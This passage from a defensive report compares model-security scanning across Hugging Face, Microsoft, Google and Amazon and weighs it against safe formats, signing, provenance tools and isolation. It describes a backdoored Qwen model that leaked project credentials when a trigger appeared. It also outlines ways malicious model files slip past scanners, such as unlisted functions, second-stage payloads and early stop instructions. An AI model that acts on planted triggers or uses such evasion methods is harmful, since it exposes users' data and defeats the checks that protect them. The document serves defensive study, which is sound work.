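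Visitors see the results in a "File Security Scans" panel. Protect AI and JFrog also explain their findings on their own sites. If a scanner marks at least one file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns anyone who visits the repository and advises the owner to remove the file. The file stays in place until someone removes it, after which the repository appears safe again.

Protect AI, JFrog and Cisco provide scan results to everyone on the Hugging Face hub, and sell ways to enforce them. Protect AI offers automatic blocking of flagged models to Guardian customers, JFrog sells a product that stops downloads of high-risk models, and Cisco's Secure Access can restrict which Hugging Face repositories employees reach.

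A warning is useful only if people take it seriously. In March 2025, JFrog said that Hugging Face had marked more than 28,000 models as suspicious, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users had learned to ignore the label. It also examined models that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and judged more than 96% of those warnings to be false alarms. JFrog was promoting a scanner meant to fix this problem, so its figures need independent confirmation. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, part of JFrog's documentation, also warns that some models the hub marks "Dangerous" are harmless and some malicious ones lack the mark.

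### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry was called Azure AI Studio when Microsoft announced the HiddenLayer integration in May 2024. HiddenLayer's Model Scanner would check third-party and open models before Microsoft added them to the collection it curated. Microsoft's catalogue then had more than a thousand open models. The announcement named four checks:

- Malware analysis looks for malicious code embedded in a model.
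- Vulnerability assessment looks for published security flaws and for zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers could use before a fix exists.
- Backdoor detection looks for signs that an attacker has compromised the model's supply chain or planted a backdoor. The announcement's two examples are arbitrary code execution and network calls.
- Model integrity analysis examines the model's layers, components and tensors (arrays of numbers) for tampering or corruption.

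Each scanned model's card would show a verification from HiddenLayer. Dang also listed three groups that HiddenLayer did not scan "today": models fine-tuned by customers, models imported directly from Hugging Face, and proprietary models that Microsoft offered as a service, such as those in Azure OpenAI Service. The last group included some of the platform's most prominent models.

By March 2025, Microsoft said it ran the same four checks on its "highest-visibility models". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses almost the same wording. That wording sounds narrower than the original promise to scan third-party and open models before adding them to the curated collection. Microsoft may have reduced the coverage, or it may have described the existing coverage more accurately. In the March 2025 post, Microsoft did not say how visible a model had to be.

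If most customers use a small number of popular models, scanning those first protects the most people. But a typosquatting attack usually involves an obscure publisher, so its model may not be among those scanned first. Protect AI's promise to scan every model on Hugging Face addresses this problem. Microsoft's selective check doesn't, unless another scan covers the remaining models.

Some models get more than an automated scan. Microsoft said that for DeepSeek-R1, experts examined the source code, and red teams (groups that imitate attackers) tested the system. In March 2025, Microsoft had not yet added a label for this extra work, so a customer could see from a model's card that it had been through the standard scan, but not whether experts had also examined it.

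The absence of a label was no easier to interpret. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, asked about a widely used sentence-comparison model that the catalogue showed as not scanned. Ng wanted to know whether this meant the model was unsafe, whether Microsoft made any other checks, and whether Microsoft stored a copy or downloaded the files from the original source. The model's address showed that it came from the Hugging Face part of the catalogue.

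#### The Hugging Face collection

Two months later, Microsoft and Hugging Face expanded this part of the catalogue to more than 10,000 models. According to Hugging Face (2025), each model had to pass the hub's security tests, including those by Guardian and JFrog, store its weights in safetensors, and run without custom Python code from its repository. Sambasivam (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Microsoft and Hugging Face expand collaboration to accelerate Open-Source AI Innovation*, said that Hugging Face had scanned every model in the collection. A model without a HiddenLayer label could therefore still have passed several other scanners.

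Hugging Face's instructions for requesting a new model allow exceptions to the rule about custom code if someone has checked the code manually or if it comes from an organisation that Hugging Face has already verified. The second exception relies on the publisher's identity rather than an inspection of each model, so it would offer no protection if an attacker took over a verified organisation's account.

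Hugging Face (2026) described a fuller process in July 2026, when a new version of the collection was available in preview:

1. The two companies pick candidates from models that are popular on Hugging Face or that customers and partners have requested.
2. They review the licence and inspect the repository for custom code. If loading the model would run a third party's Python, they fix the problem or leave the model out.
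3. Microsoft builds the container images that will run the models, scans them for published vulnerabilities and signs them.
4. They download the weights once, check them against the published model card and store them in Microsoft's cloud.
5. They test each combination of model, container and hardware before adding it to the catalogue.

Only some of these steps involve scanning for malicious code. The third checks for known flaws in the software that runs the model, and the fifth tests performance and whether the model responds correctly to requests. Requiring safetensors and restricting custom code probably protect customers more than another malware scan would, because they remove two common ways for a model to run code.

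#### Whether the exclusions still hold

Microsoft's later posts do not make clear whether HiddenLayer still leaves out the three groups named in 2024. Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew the exclusions in its March 2025 post. Other checks now cover part of the gap.

Models in the Hugging Face collection go through the process described above. The collection's entry rules do not apply to a model that a customer downloads from Hugging Face and uploads to a workspace, or to one that the customer has fine-tuned. Microsoft now offers a separate scanner for such models, but the customer has to turn it on. Microsoft's descriptions of that scanner do not indicate that it replaces the missing HiddenLayer check for proprietary models offered as a service. Customers of those models depend on Microsoft and the model's developer for any check of the files.

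### Defender AI model scanning

The separate scanner is part of Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which monitors the security of a customer's cloud systems. Its public preview was due to start on 1 April 2026, according to *New innovations in Microsoft Defender* (parulseth, 2026). The scanner was still in preview in June, when Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* listed it among Microsoft's new security tools and described it as covering the platform's own models and third-party ones.

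Defender scans models that customers have registered in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and managing models. It therefore covers customers' own copies, the most obvious omission in the 2024 arrangement. Developers can also scan a model from the command line while building an application, and can set up the process to block the deployment of unscanned models.

The scanner supports pickle, safetensors, GGUF, ONNX and many other formats. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* sets out several limits:

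- The customer must enable a paid Defender plan and its model security component. The preview adds no charge for the scans themselves, but Microsoft may change the licence later.
- Defender cannot scan files larger than 10 gigabytes.
- The automatic scan runs once a week.
- Workspaces and registries that use a private link, a connection that keeps traffic off the public internet, are not supported.

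A file that stores each weight in two bytes reaches the 10-gigabyte size limit at about five billion weights, and many language models are larger. Publishers often split safetensors weights across several files, each of which may be small enough to scan. GGUF models usually come as one file, so a large one is more likely to exceed the limit.

The weekly schedule also leaves a gap. If a team registers a model the day after a scan and doesn't run the command-line tool, it could use the model unscanned for almost a week. The private-link restriction excludes customers who have taken extra care to isolate their systems, so they would need another scanner.

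Security teams see the results in Defender with a severity rating and advice on what to do. A high-confidence malware detection also raises an alert. These results are more useful to them than a badge on a model card because they are attached to the copy in the customer's own account. However, people browsing the catalogue don't see the results.

Microsoft's 2024 promise that customers don't need to act applies only to the catalogue scan. In *AI security best practices*, Microsoft still tells customers to configure automated scanning, keep a register of approved models and test models against hostile inputs before deployment.

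### Google's Model Garden

Google's checks depend on where a model comes from. For third-party models from "featured partners", Google Cloud says it scans the checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights, "to ensure authenticity". This suggests Google checks that the files came from the partner and nobody has changed them. Google may also scan them for malware, but it doesn't say so. A genuine file can still contain malicious code if an attacker compromised the partner before publication.

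For models from Hugging Face, Google relies on scans by Hugging Face and its third-party scanner. These scans check for malware, dangerous pickle files, Keras Lambda layers and secrets. Google also tests the containers it provides for running and fine-tuning models, and scans them for vulnerabilities.

Google blocks the deployment of models that Hugging Face's scans found unsafe. If a model is only suspicious, or might be able to execute remote code, Google still lets customers deploy it but displays a warning and recommends a thorough review first.

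This rule goes further than Hugging Face's warning because a customer cannot click past an "unsafe" verdict in Model Garden. But a customer could still deploy a model marked only "suspicious", the label given to the Keras model in which JFrog found a command to open the Windows calculator. Another model with that label could contain a much more harmful hidden command.

The rule can also block harmless models. JFrog gives the example of a benign test file that was marked "unsafe" because it used `getattr`. If Hugging Face mislabels a model in this way, a Google customer loses access to it in Model Garden, while a visitor to Hugging Face can read the warning and decide whether to use the model. Blocking all suspicious models would stop more attacks but, judging by JFrog's count of 28,000, would also remove many legitimate models.

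Google's rule leaves the hardest cases to the customer. Reviewing a suspicious model thoroughly requires the expertise that a central scan was supposed to make unnecessary. An organisation without that expertise can set a Model Garden policy that allows only models it has approved. Google does not explain what happens to a Hugging Face model whose scan is unfinished or has failed.

### Amazon Bedrock

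Amazon Bedrock is Amazon's service for using AI models. Its Custom Model Import feature differs from a catalogue because the customer supplies the files. A customer might import a model it fine-tuned elsewhere or downloaded from Hugging Face.

AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* does not mention a malware scan, but it does restrict what customers can import. The weights must be in safetensors, and the model must use a supported tokenizer and a supported architecture, such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen. The required files are weights, configuration and tokenizer files, none of which are Python code. These restrictions should prevent the most direct attacks, since Bedrock does not need to deserialise a pickle or run a stranger's code to define the architecture. An imported model can still contain a program in its chat template, because Amazon also provides guidance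 on importing custom templates.

AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* also strongly recommends the safetensors format for imported models. It covers encryption, access permissions and network isolation, but does not mention scanning the imported model.

Customers can arrange a scan before importing a model. In a post on its partner blog, AWS describes users calling Protect AI's Guardian to do this. Protect AI's *Implementing Advanced Model Security for Custom Model Import in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) gives an example with a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Guardian scanned the model on its way from Hugging Face and passed it. Protect AI then added a malicious pickle to the customer's storage to imitate an insider attack, and a second scan found it.

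The example makes a good case for scanning again after a model enters the company. It doesn't show that the added pickle would have run in Bedrock, which takes weights in safetensors format and has no obvious reason to load an extra pickle file. The danger would be greater for an employee who opened that file on another machine. Protect AI says responsibility passes to the customer once a model enters the customer's environment, so this scan is the customer's job even though a specialist company supplies the scanner.

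Amazon also offers models through Bedrock Marketplace and SageMaker JumpStart. The import rules cover files that customers bring to Bedrock, so customers shouldn't assume the same rules protect them in those two catalogues. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered* treats both imports and new Marketplace endpoints (the addresses through which software calls a model) as worth investigating, because the model may have come from outside the organisation.

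### What "backdoor detection" covers

The examples in HiddenLayer's description of backdoor detection are arbitrary code execution and network calls, which are things a program does to a computer. Many readers would expect a backdoor detector to find a model that behaves normally until it sees a secret phrase, but a backdoor of that kind is in the model's weights and can work without running arbitrary code or making network calls.

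HiddenLayer's explanation of its label in Microsoft's catalogue supports the narrow reading. It lists seven risks of using outside models:

- network requests
- files hidden inside the model
- arbitrary code execution
- compressed files that expand enough to crash a system
- unsafe Python modules
- access to local files
- ordinary software vulnerabilities

None of them is a learned response to a trigger. The explanation says the scanner looks for "backdoors", but its list of key capabilities leaves out the separate backdoor check that appeared in the announcement.

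The model integrity check is harder to interpret. It examines tensors, which include the weights, but HiddenLayer's description of the check does not claim that it can find a backdoor in the weights of a poisoned model. The check could look for files hidden in the tensors by steganography (hiding data inside other data), which HiddenLayer mentions as one way to conceal a file in a model. Finding a backdoor is a different task, because a backdoor consists of ordinary learned weights and nothing in the file has to be corrupt.

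Microsoft's 2026 post on backdoored language models presents malware scanning in Foundry as a defence against tampered code, not against poisoned weights. The post makes this limit clear, but a customer who sees only the words "backdoor detection" could easily miss it.

Other companies use the word "backdoor" differently. In its Bedrock example, Protect AI defines backdoor threats as hidden triggers that make a model produce unexpected or malicious outputs, which sounds much more like a weight backdoor. But the backdoor module it announced for Guardian looks for architectural backdoors, not learned ones. When Microsoft announced Defender scanning, it promised to identify "embedded backdoors", but the product's documentation lists malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets instead. Customers should ask a supplier which kind of backdoor its scanner can find and how.

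Two descriptions of HiddenLayer's label differ in a similar way. The 2024 press release promised verification that models were "free from cybersecurity vulnerabilities, malware, and other signs of tampering". HiddenLayer later explained that it provides verification when it has completed its scan. The second claim is easier to defend, because a scanner can establish that it finished its checks but cannot prove that a model contains no unknown flaw.

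### The platforms compared

| Platform or service | Models covered | Who scans and when | What the customer sees | Main exclusions or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Files on the hub | Hugging Face and its partners; malware scan at each commit | File badges, warnings and links to findings | Flagged files can remain; a missing badge can mean a pending or failed scan |
| Foundry, curated models | "High-visibility" models | HiddenLayer under the 2024 arrangement, before listing | Verification on the model card | At launch: customers' fine-tuned models, direct Hugging Face imports and proprietary models |
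| Foundry, Hugging Face collection | Selected open models | Hugging Face's scanners, with further screening by both companies before listing | The model's presence in the collection | Some custom code allowed after review or from verified organisations |
| Defender AI model scanning (preview) | Customers' models in Azure Machine Learning | Microsoft, weekly; developers can also scan on demand | Findings, severity ratings and alerts in Defender | Files over 10 GB; workspaces and registries with a private link |
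| Model Garden, partner models | Third-party models from featured partners | Checkpoint scans; Google gives no schedule | Google specifies no label | Stated purpose is authenticity, with no mention of malware |
| Model Garden, Hugging Face models | Models from the hub | Hugging Face and its third-party scanner | A block on unsafe models and a warning on suspicious ones | Customers can still deploy suspicious models |
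| Bedrock Custom Model Import | Models that customers supply | No malware scan mentioned; customers can run their own before import | No scan label mentioned | Protection comes mainly from limits on formats and architectures |

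## The case for putting safe formats, provenance and isolation first

A scanner protects customers only if it detects the attack. A company can reduce the risk from undetected attacks by requiring file formats that contain no executable code, checking that a model came from a publisher it trusts, and running the model where it can do little harm. Scanners would then deal with whatever gets past these controls.

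Researchers at F5 Labs who studied Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) also warned that "repository-level scanning should not be treated as a guarantee of safety", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

### Formats and loaders that limit what a file can do

A safetensors file can't contain function calls, so nobody has to separate harmless ones from hostile ones. The program that loads the file also does very little, which makes it easier to check. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format.

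An organisation can write this preference into its deployment rules. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives a ban on pickle models as an example. The ban has to apply to the file that the software loads, because many repositories contain the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in place for older software. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and a customer who saw a safetensors file in one of them could still have loaded the pickle.

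Some publishers offer models only as pickle files. Converting one to safetensors usually means loading it once, which has to be done on an isolated machine. The alternative is PyTorch's restricted "weights-only" loader, which checks the file's functions against a permitted list before calling them. Because the loader does this check itself, an attacker can't exploit a difference between how a scanner and the loader read the file.

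The permitted list covers what PyTorch needs to rebuild ordinary weights, but some harmless models need more. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and compared the functions in their files with PyTorch's list. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model would not load. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Many of the functions missing from the list came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers.

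One model that the restricted loader refuses, `ner-english-fast`, picks out names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. Its library, flair, switches off the restricted loader so that its models will work, which leaves the user relying on Hugging Face's pickle scanner to warn of suspicious imports. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to review its operations by hand and then read flair's source code, which few customers would do for every model.

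### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to automate this review. The program that trained and saved a model is rarely public, but the library's source code usually is, and PickleBall uses it as follows:

1. The user supplies the library's source code and the name of the class, or type of object, that the library loads.
2. PickleBall checks whether the class names its own function for rebuilding an object. If so, it permits that function. If not, it permits the class itself.
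3. It repeats this for every type of object stored inside the first one, and for the objects inside those, until none remain.
4. It writes two lists, one of names that a model file may import and a shorter one of functions that the file may call.
5. When someone loads a model, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle module and enforces both lists.

For the library that loads recent YOLO models, PickleBall permitted 1,816 imports but only 61 calls. A file may refer to or create most of the imported components, but may not call them as functions. Keeping separate lists for imports and calls leaves an attacker with far fewer functions to misuse.

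Analysing Python source code is inexact, so PickleBall's list of allowed imports sometimes omits a name that a harmless model imports. When a file imports a name that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models loaded this way because the missing items were leftover training records that nothing used.

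The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Existing scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall blocked all 84. It loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and each gave the same output as with ordinary pickle loading.

The researchers ran three other tools on the same files.

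| Tool | Type | Malicious models caught or blocked (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 |

ModelScan missed five files that used functions not on its forbidden list and three that loaded a second payload as they ran. It also missed one with an extra stop instruction, which made the scanner finish early, although that file's malicious code would not have run under normal loading. ModelTracer flagged only certain system calls, such as those that open a network connection, so it missed models that read or wrote files they should not have accessed.

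These results favour restricted loaders for anyone whose main concern is malicious pickle code. However, a loader that wrongly rejects a safe model leaves the user unable to load it, whereas a scanner's false alarm gives them a warning to investigate. The quickest way around a wrong rejection is to turn off the protection, as flair's developers did.

PickleBall's refusals were concentrated in a few libraries. YOLO models accounted for 44 of the 51 refusals, mainly because their files and the library used different names for the same components. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 harmless models that weren't YOLO models, or 96%. The test set seems to have contained more unusual models than a typical customer would encounter, since PyTorch's loader refused 38% of the test set's harmless models, compared with 15% of the repositories in the wider survey.

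PickleBall's perfect record against malicious models needs more caution because none of the 84 files was designed to defeat it. An attacker might combine permitted functions, or give them unusual arguments, to do something the list was meant to prevent. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but left the question open. Loaders can also have flaws, as Keras's repeated trouble with safe mode showed.

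PickleBall is fast enough for everyday use. It took a median of 14 seconds to produce the lists for a library, and enforcing them added 1.75% to the median loading time. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could process it. Library developers could do this work once and publish the lists with each release. Until they do, a customer without programming skills would struggle to use PickleBall.

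Supporters of scanning can reply that pickle isn't going away soon. In March 2025, 21% of popular Hugging Face repositories offered models only in pickle. These models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and more than 500 came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Even when a developer releases a large language model in safetensors, people who fine-tune it may add pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an added pickle file containing the training settings.

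The strength of this reply depends on what the customer needs. Qin and colleagues found that pickle is much less common in recently created repositories, and the main language models come in safer formats. A company choosing one of those models can refuse pickle with little inconvenience. A company that depends on an older library for speech or image recognition may have no alternative to pickle, and it has good reason to scan. So does any customer whose model comes with Python code or a chat template.

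### Establishing what the file is

Safe formats do not check the weights themselves. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and argues that trust should begin with verifying where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. Even if nobody can tell from the weights how a model will behave, a customer can still check that they are the ones the publisher released.

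Microsoft and NVIDIA took the same position in a joint paper on open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Help Net Security, the companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior" because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

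The order matters because someone may modify, repackage or redistribute a model before a customer receives it. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance, so a customer who tested only performance would not notice. The original developer's safety tests would help little, because they were run on different weights.

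#### How signing works

A cryptographic digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one weight out of billions gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

A digest on its own can reveal accidental damage, but it offers little protection against an attacker who controls the download page. The attacker could replace the model and its published digest together. A digital signature solves this by tying the digest to a key that only the publisher should have. The publisher signs a model in four steps:

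1. A program calculates a digest for each file, including the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest, arranged in a standard form so that every computer produces the same bytes.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret.
4. The publisher releases the signature and manifest alongside the model, whose own files stay unchanged.

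The customer then reverses the process:

1. The customer decides whose signatures to accept.
2. A program uses the matching public key to check that the accepted publisher signed this manifest.
3. It recalculates the digests from the files on the customer's disk and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, verification fails.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for these signatures. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, had released the first full version of its signing software two months earlier. One signature can cover a model of any size or format. Large models may take a long time to process, so the software can calculate several digests at once. A customer who needs only the safetensors version can skip the other files.

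Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, and anyone who steals it can produce signatures that look genuine. Publishers can reduce this risk with Sigstore, a free signing service that creates a short-lived key and ties it to a known identity. Sigstore records each signature in a permanent public log, where publishers can watch for signatures in their name that they didn't make and customers can check that a signature appears.

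If a publisher signs a model just before release, an insider could have tampered with it between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It advises customers to verify the files after downloading them and again just before loading them, in case they changed in between.

#### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed these exact files, but not that the files are safe. An attacker can sign a malicious pickle, and the signature will still verify. An honest publisher may also sign a model without realising that someone poisoned its training data. The protection that signing provides therefore depends mostly on whose signatures the customer chooses to accept.

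Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If Alibaba had signed the original and a customer accepted only Alibaba's signature, the altered copy would fail verification even if nobody had detected the backdoor. But Alibaba's signature would not match any version that somebody else had fine-tuned, whether honest or malicious. A customer who wanted such a version would have to decide whether to trust the person who made the changes.

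Signing also reduces how much customers have to trust the hub. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model. That is true only if customers require a signature, because an attacker who can replace the model can also delete its signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. This is more practical than rejecting every unsigned model, but an organisation that follows this advice may respond to a deleted signature only by recording the risk.

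HiddenLayer, which supplies the scanner for Microsoft's catalogue, also supports the signing format. Its staff, with colleagues from Google and NVIDIA, announced OpenSSF's software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, and the company says it is proud to have helped drive the project. It evidently doesn't regard signatures as a rival to its scanning product. A signature can identify an altered copy that no scanner would flag, and a scanner may find malicious code in a file with a valid signature.

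#### When publishers do not sign

Supporters of scanning can reply that customers can't verify a signature that doesn't exist. Many repositories offer little cryptographic evidence of a model's origin or later changes, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. A scanner can examine an unsigned model today, even if its publisher changes nothing.

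Better tools alone may not lead more developers to sign their models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with two software package registries and a container image registry. It found that requiring signatures increased their number, while dedicated tools improved their quality. News of attacks influenced signing less than registry policy did. Developers who began signing usually continued.

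Hugging Face could therefore do more than any individual customer by requiring signatures for popular models. NVIDIA, a co-author of the "provenance before behavior" advice, may soon decide whether it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face, the largest hub, for $12.93 billion.

The first tools to follow the joint paper deal mostly with model behaviour. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other companies. It uses the two companies' shared list of risks to test models and to measure whether further training reduces those risks. Customers still need separate tools to establish provenance.

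### Tracing a model's ancestry

A customer with an unsigned model can still look for evidence of its origin in the model card, which may name the base model that the developer started from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models had a tag naming a base model, and that publishers had declared the training datasets for 7.1%. Developers trained some of the rest from scratch, so those models had no base model to name. But a publisher can also omit the tag or enter a false one.

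Cisco's Model Provenance Kit looks for evidence in the model itself. It compares two language models, or other models with the same basic design, and estimates whether they share an origin. Help Net Security describes two stages. The kit begins with the configuration and other structural details, which take milliseconds to compare and resolve many cases. If these are ambiguous, it loads the weights and calculates five measures:

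| What the kit compares | Why it can reveal a shared origin |
|---|---|
| Relationships between the numbers that represent different tokens | Each training run produces its own pattern, which survives fine-tuning |
| The sizes of those token representations | They reflect how often words appeared in the training data |
| Small layers that keep numbers within a workable range | Fine-tuning changes them very little |
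| How the weights' overall magnitude varies from the first layer to the last | Separate training runs give different curves, even for the same architecture |
| Individual weights in matching layers | Separately trained models show almost no correlation |

The kit combines these measures into a score between 0 and 1. It leaves out tokenizers because unrelated developers often use the same one. A customer can compare two models or search for a model's likely relatives in Cisco's database, which initially covered about 150 base models.

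Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones. With a threshold of 0.70, the kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. Judging by the published error rates, it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers. A benchmark this small, chosen by the tool's developer, is weak evidence of how well the kit would detect a model altered to disguise its origin.

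Knowing a model's ancestry is valuable after an incident. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, a company needs to know which of its models are derived from that one, whatever their model cards claim. The same information can also show that a supposedly original model is a modified copy of someone else's.

The kit doesn't show whether the modification was harmful. It would probably correctly identify ProjectDiscovery's altered model as a relative of Qwen, but an honest fine-tuned copy would get much the same result. Finding suspicious changes in a copy is a separate problem that requires a trustworthy original for comparison.

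### Assuming that the model is hostile

Isolation doesn't require the customer to know where a model came from or what it contains. Microsoft argues for it in *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*. Its catalogue models run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own memory, disk and network connection, and customers use them through an API. Microsoft says models "don't have any magic powers" to break out of a virtual machine, so a malicious one poses the same kind of problem as any other malicious program.

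Microsoft has long experience with that problem. Anyone can rent a virtual machine on Azure, its cloud platform, and some customers will try to attack the company's systems from inside. Azure therefore treats the software customers run as potentially hostile, an approach known as zero trust. Its protections apply to a new model from the moment it starts, whether or not a similar model has ever been scanned.

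Isolation also limits what the model's developer can learn. Microsoft says it hosts the models on its own servers, with no connection to the companies that made them, and keeps each model inside the customer's tenant, which is that customer's separate area of the cloud. The model should therefore be unable to reach another customer's data, and its developer should receive none of the prompts.

| What could suffer | Does the virtual machine protect it? |
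|---|---|
| The cloud company's own systems | Yes, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the isolation |
| Other customers' data | Yes, with the same exception |
| Data on the customer's other machines | Only if those machines are out of the model's reach |
| Data that the customer gives the model | No |
| Accounts and tools that the customer lets the model use | No |
| The accuracy of the model's answers | No |

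The exception in the first two rows is real. When Wiz ran its own code in Hugging Face's hosting environment, weaknesses around the model mattered as much as the malicious pickle. The comparison with ordinary software is also less reassuring when a model can write and run code, because a capable model with tools could search its surroundings for weaknesses, whereas an ordinary program follows the instructions it came with.

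The lower half of the table describes a bigger problem for most customers. ProjectDiscovery ran its altered Qwen model through OpenAI's Codex CLI, a tool that lets a language model work on a programmer's files. When the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials. The tool had already given the model access to them, so the attack did not require escaping any isolation. Running the project in a virtual machine would have protected the programmer's other files, but not the credentials stored in the project.

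Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, addresses part of this problem. A team evaluating a new model could run it on a temporary machine with no internet connection, passwords or real customer data. After deployment, a model that answers questions about products might have access to the product catalogue but not the customer database. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* similarly recommends, based on Microsoft's post, applying zero trust to permissions and surrounding workflows as well as to the model file.

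Microsoft doesn't treat isolation as a substitute for scanning. Its catalogue scans address some of the harm that can occur inside the customer's own tenant, where the virtual machine protects least.

Supporters of scanning can also point out that isolation doesn't identify a malicious model. Code in the model might try to reach the internet from an isolated evaluation machine, fail, and leave no obvious sign of the attempt. The team would see a model that worked well, and might then move it to a system with network access and customer records. Other customers could download the same file without knowing about the failed attack, whereas a scanner that recognised the code could warn everyone.

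A company can narrow this gap by recording what happens inside the isolated machine. An attempt to read a password file or contact an unknown address would then be evidence against the model. A dynamic scanner does essentially the same thing, so isolation and scanning can share equipment. Recording this activity would not help with a backdoor that works only through the model's answers.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls for models in use, including input and output filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. An organisation can update these controls faster than a developer can retrain and redistribute a model. But a model needs some permissions to do useful work. For example, a coding assistant has to read the code, and it needs credentials if it also publishes changes.

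## How reliably scanners recognise malicious code

A scanner can miss malicious code in a file it has read, or raise a false alarm over a harmless file. Its designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A fair test therefore has to measure both, using malicious and harmless files labelled by someone other than the scanner's maker. Few published figures come from such a test.

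### The Keras and Skops experiment

Digregorio and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Hugging Face to see whether its scanners would protect a user from the six flaws they had found in Keras and Skops. With Hugging Face's explicit permission, they uploaded the demonstration file they had written for each flaw. In a vulnerable version of the library, each file opened a command shell, a program that accepts operating-system commands.

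| Exploit | What was wrong with the library | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras 1 | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras in a model's description | Keras 3.9 |
| Keras 2 | A Lambda layer could misuse functions inside Keras and turn off safe mode | Further checks and a list of forbidden functions |
| Keras 3 | Safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format | Keras 3.11.3 |
| Skops 1 | The safety check left out part of what the loader would use | Skops 0.12.0 |
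| Skops 2 | The safety check relied on a field that the loader ignored | Skops 0.12.0 |
| Skops 3 | The tool for making model cards silently switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't in Skops's own format | Skops 0.13.0 |

The test conditions favoured the scanners. The researchers did not disguise the exploits, and they ran the test several weeks after the flaws were made public. By then, scanner companies could have read the descriptions and written a rule for each flaw.

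The researchers also uploaded three Keras models as controls, each saved in both the newer `.keras` format and HDF5. One had no Lambda layer, one had a Lambda layer that did nothing, and one had a Lambda layer that opened the same command shell. The malicious HDF5 control was identical to the third Keras exploit, so the test used 11 different files, seven malicious and four harmless.

Two of the four scanners each gave the same verdict for all 11 files. ClamAV reported "No issue", which the researchers expected from a general antivirus program, and picklescan reported "not a pickle".

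| File | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras 1 | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras 2 | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras 3 (malicious Lambda layer, HDF5) | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops 1 | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops 2 | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops 3 | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
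| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, `.keras` | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, `.keras` | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| No Lambda layer, HDF5 | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

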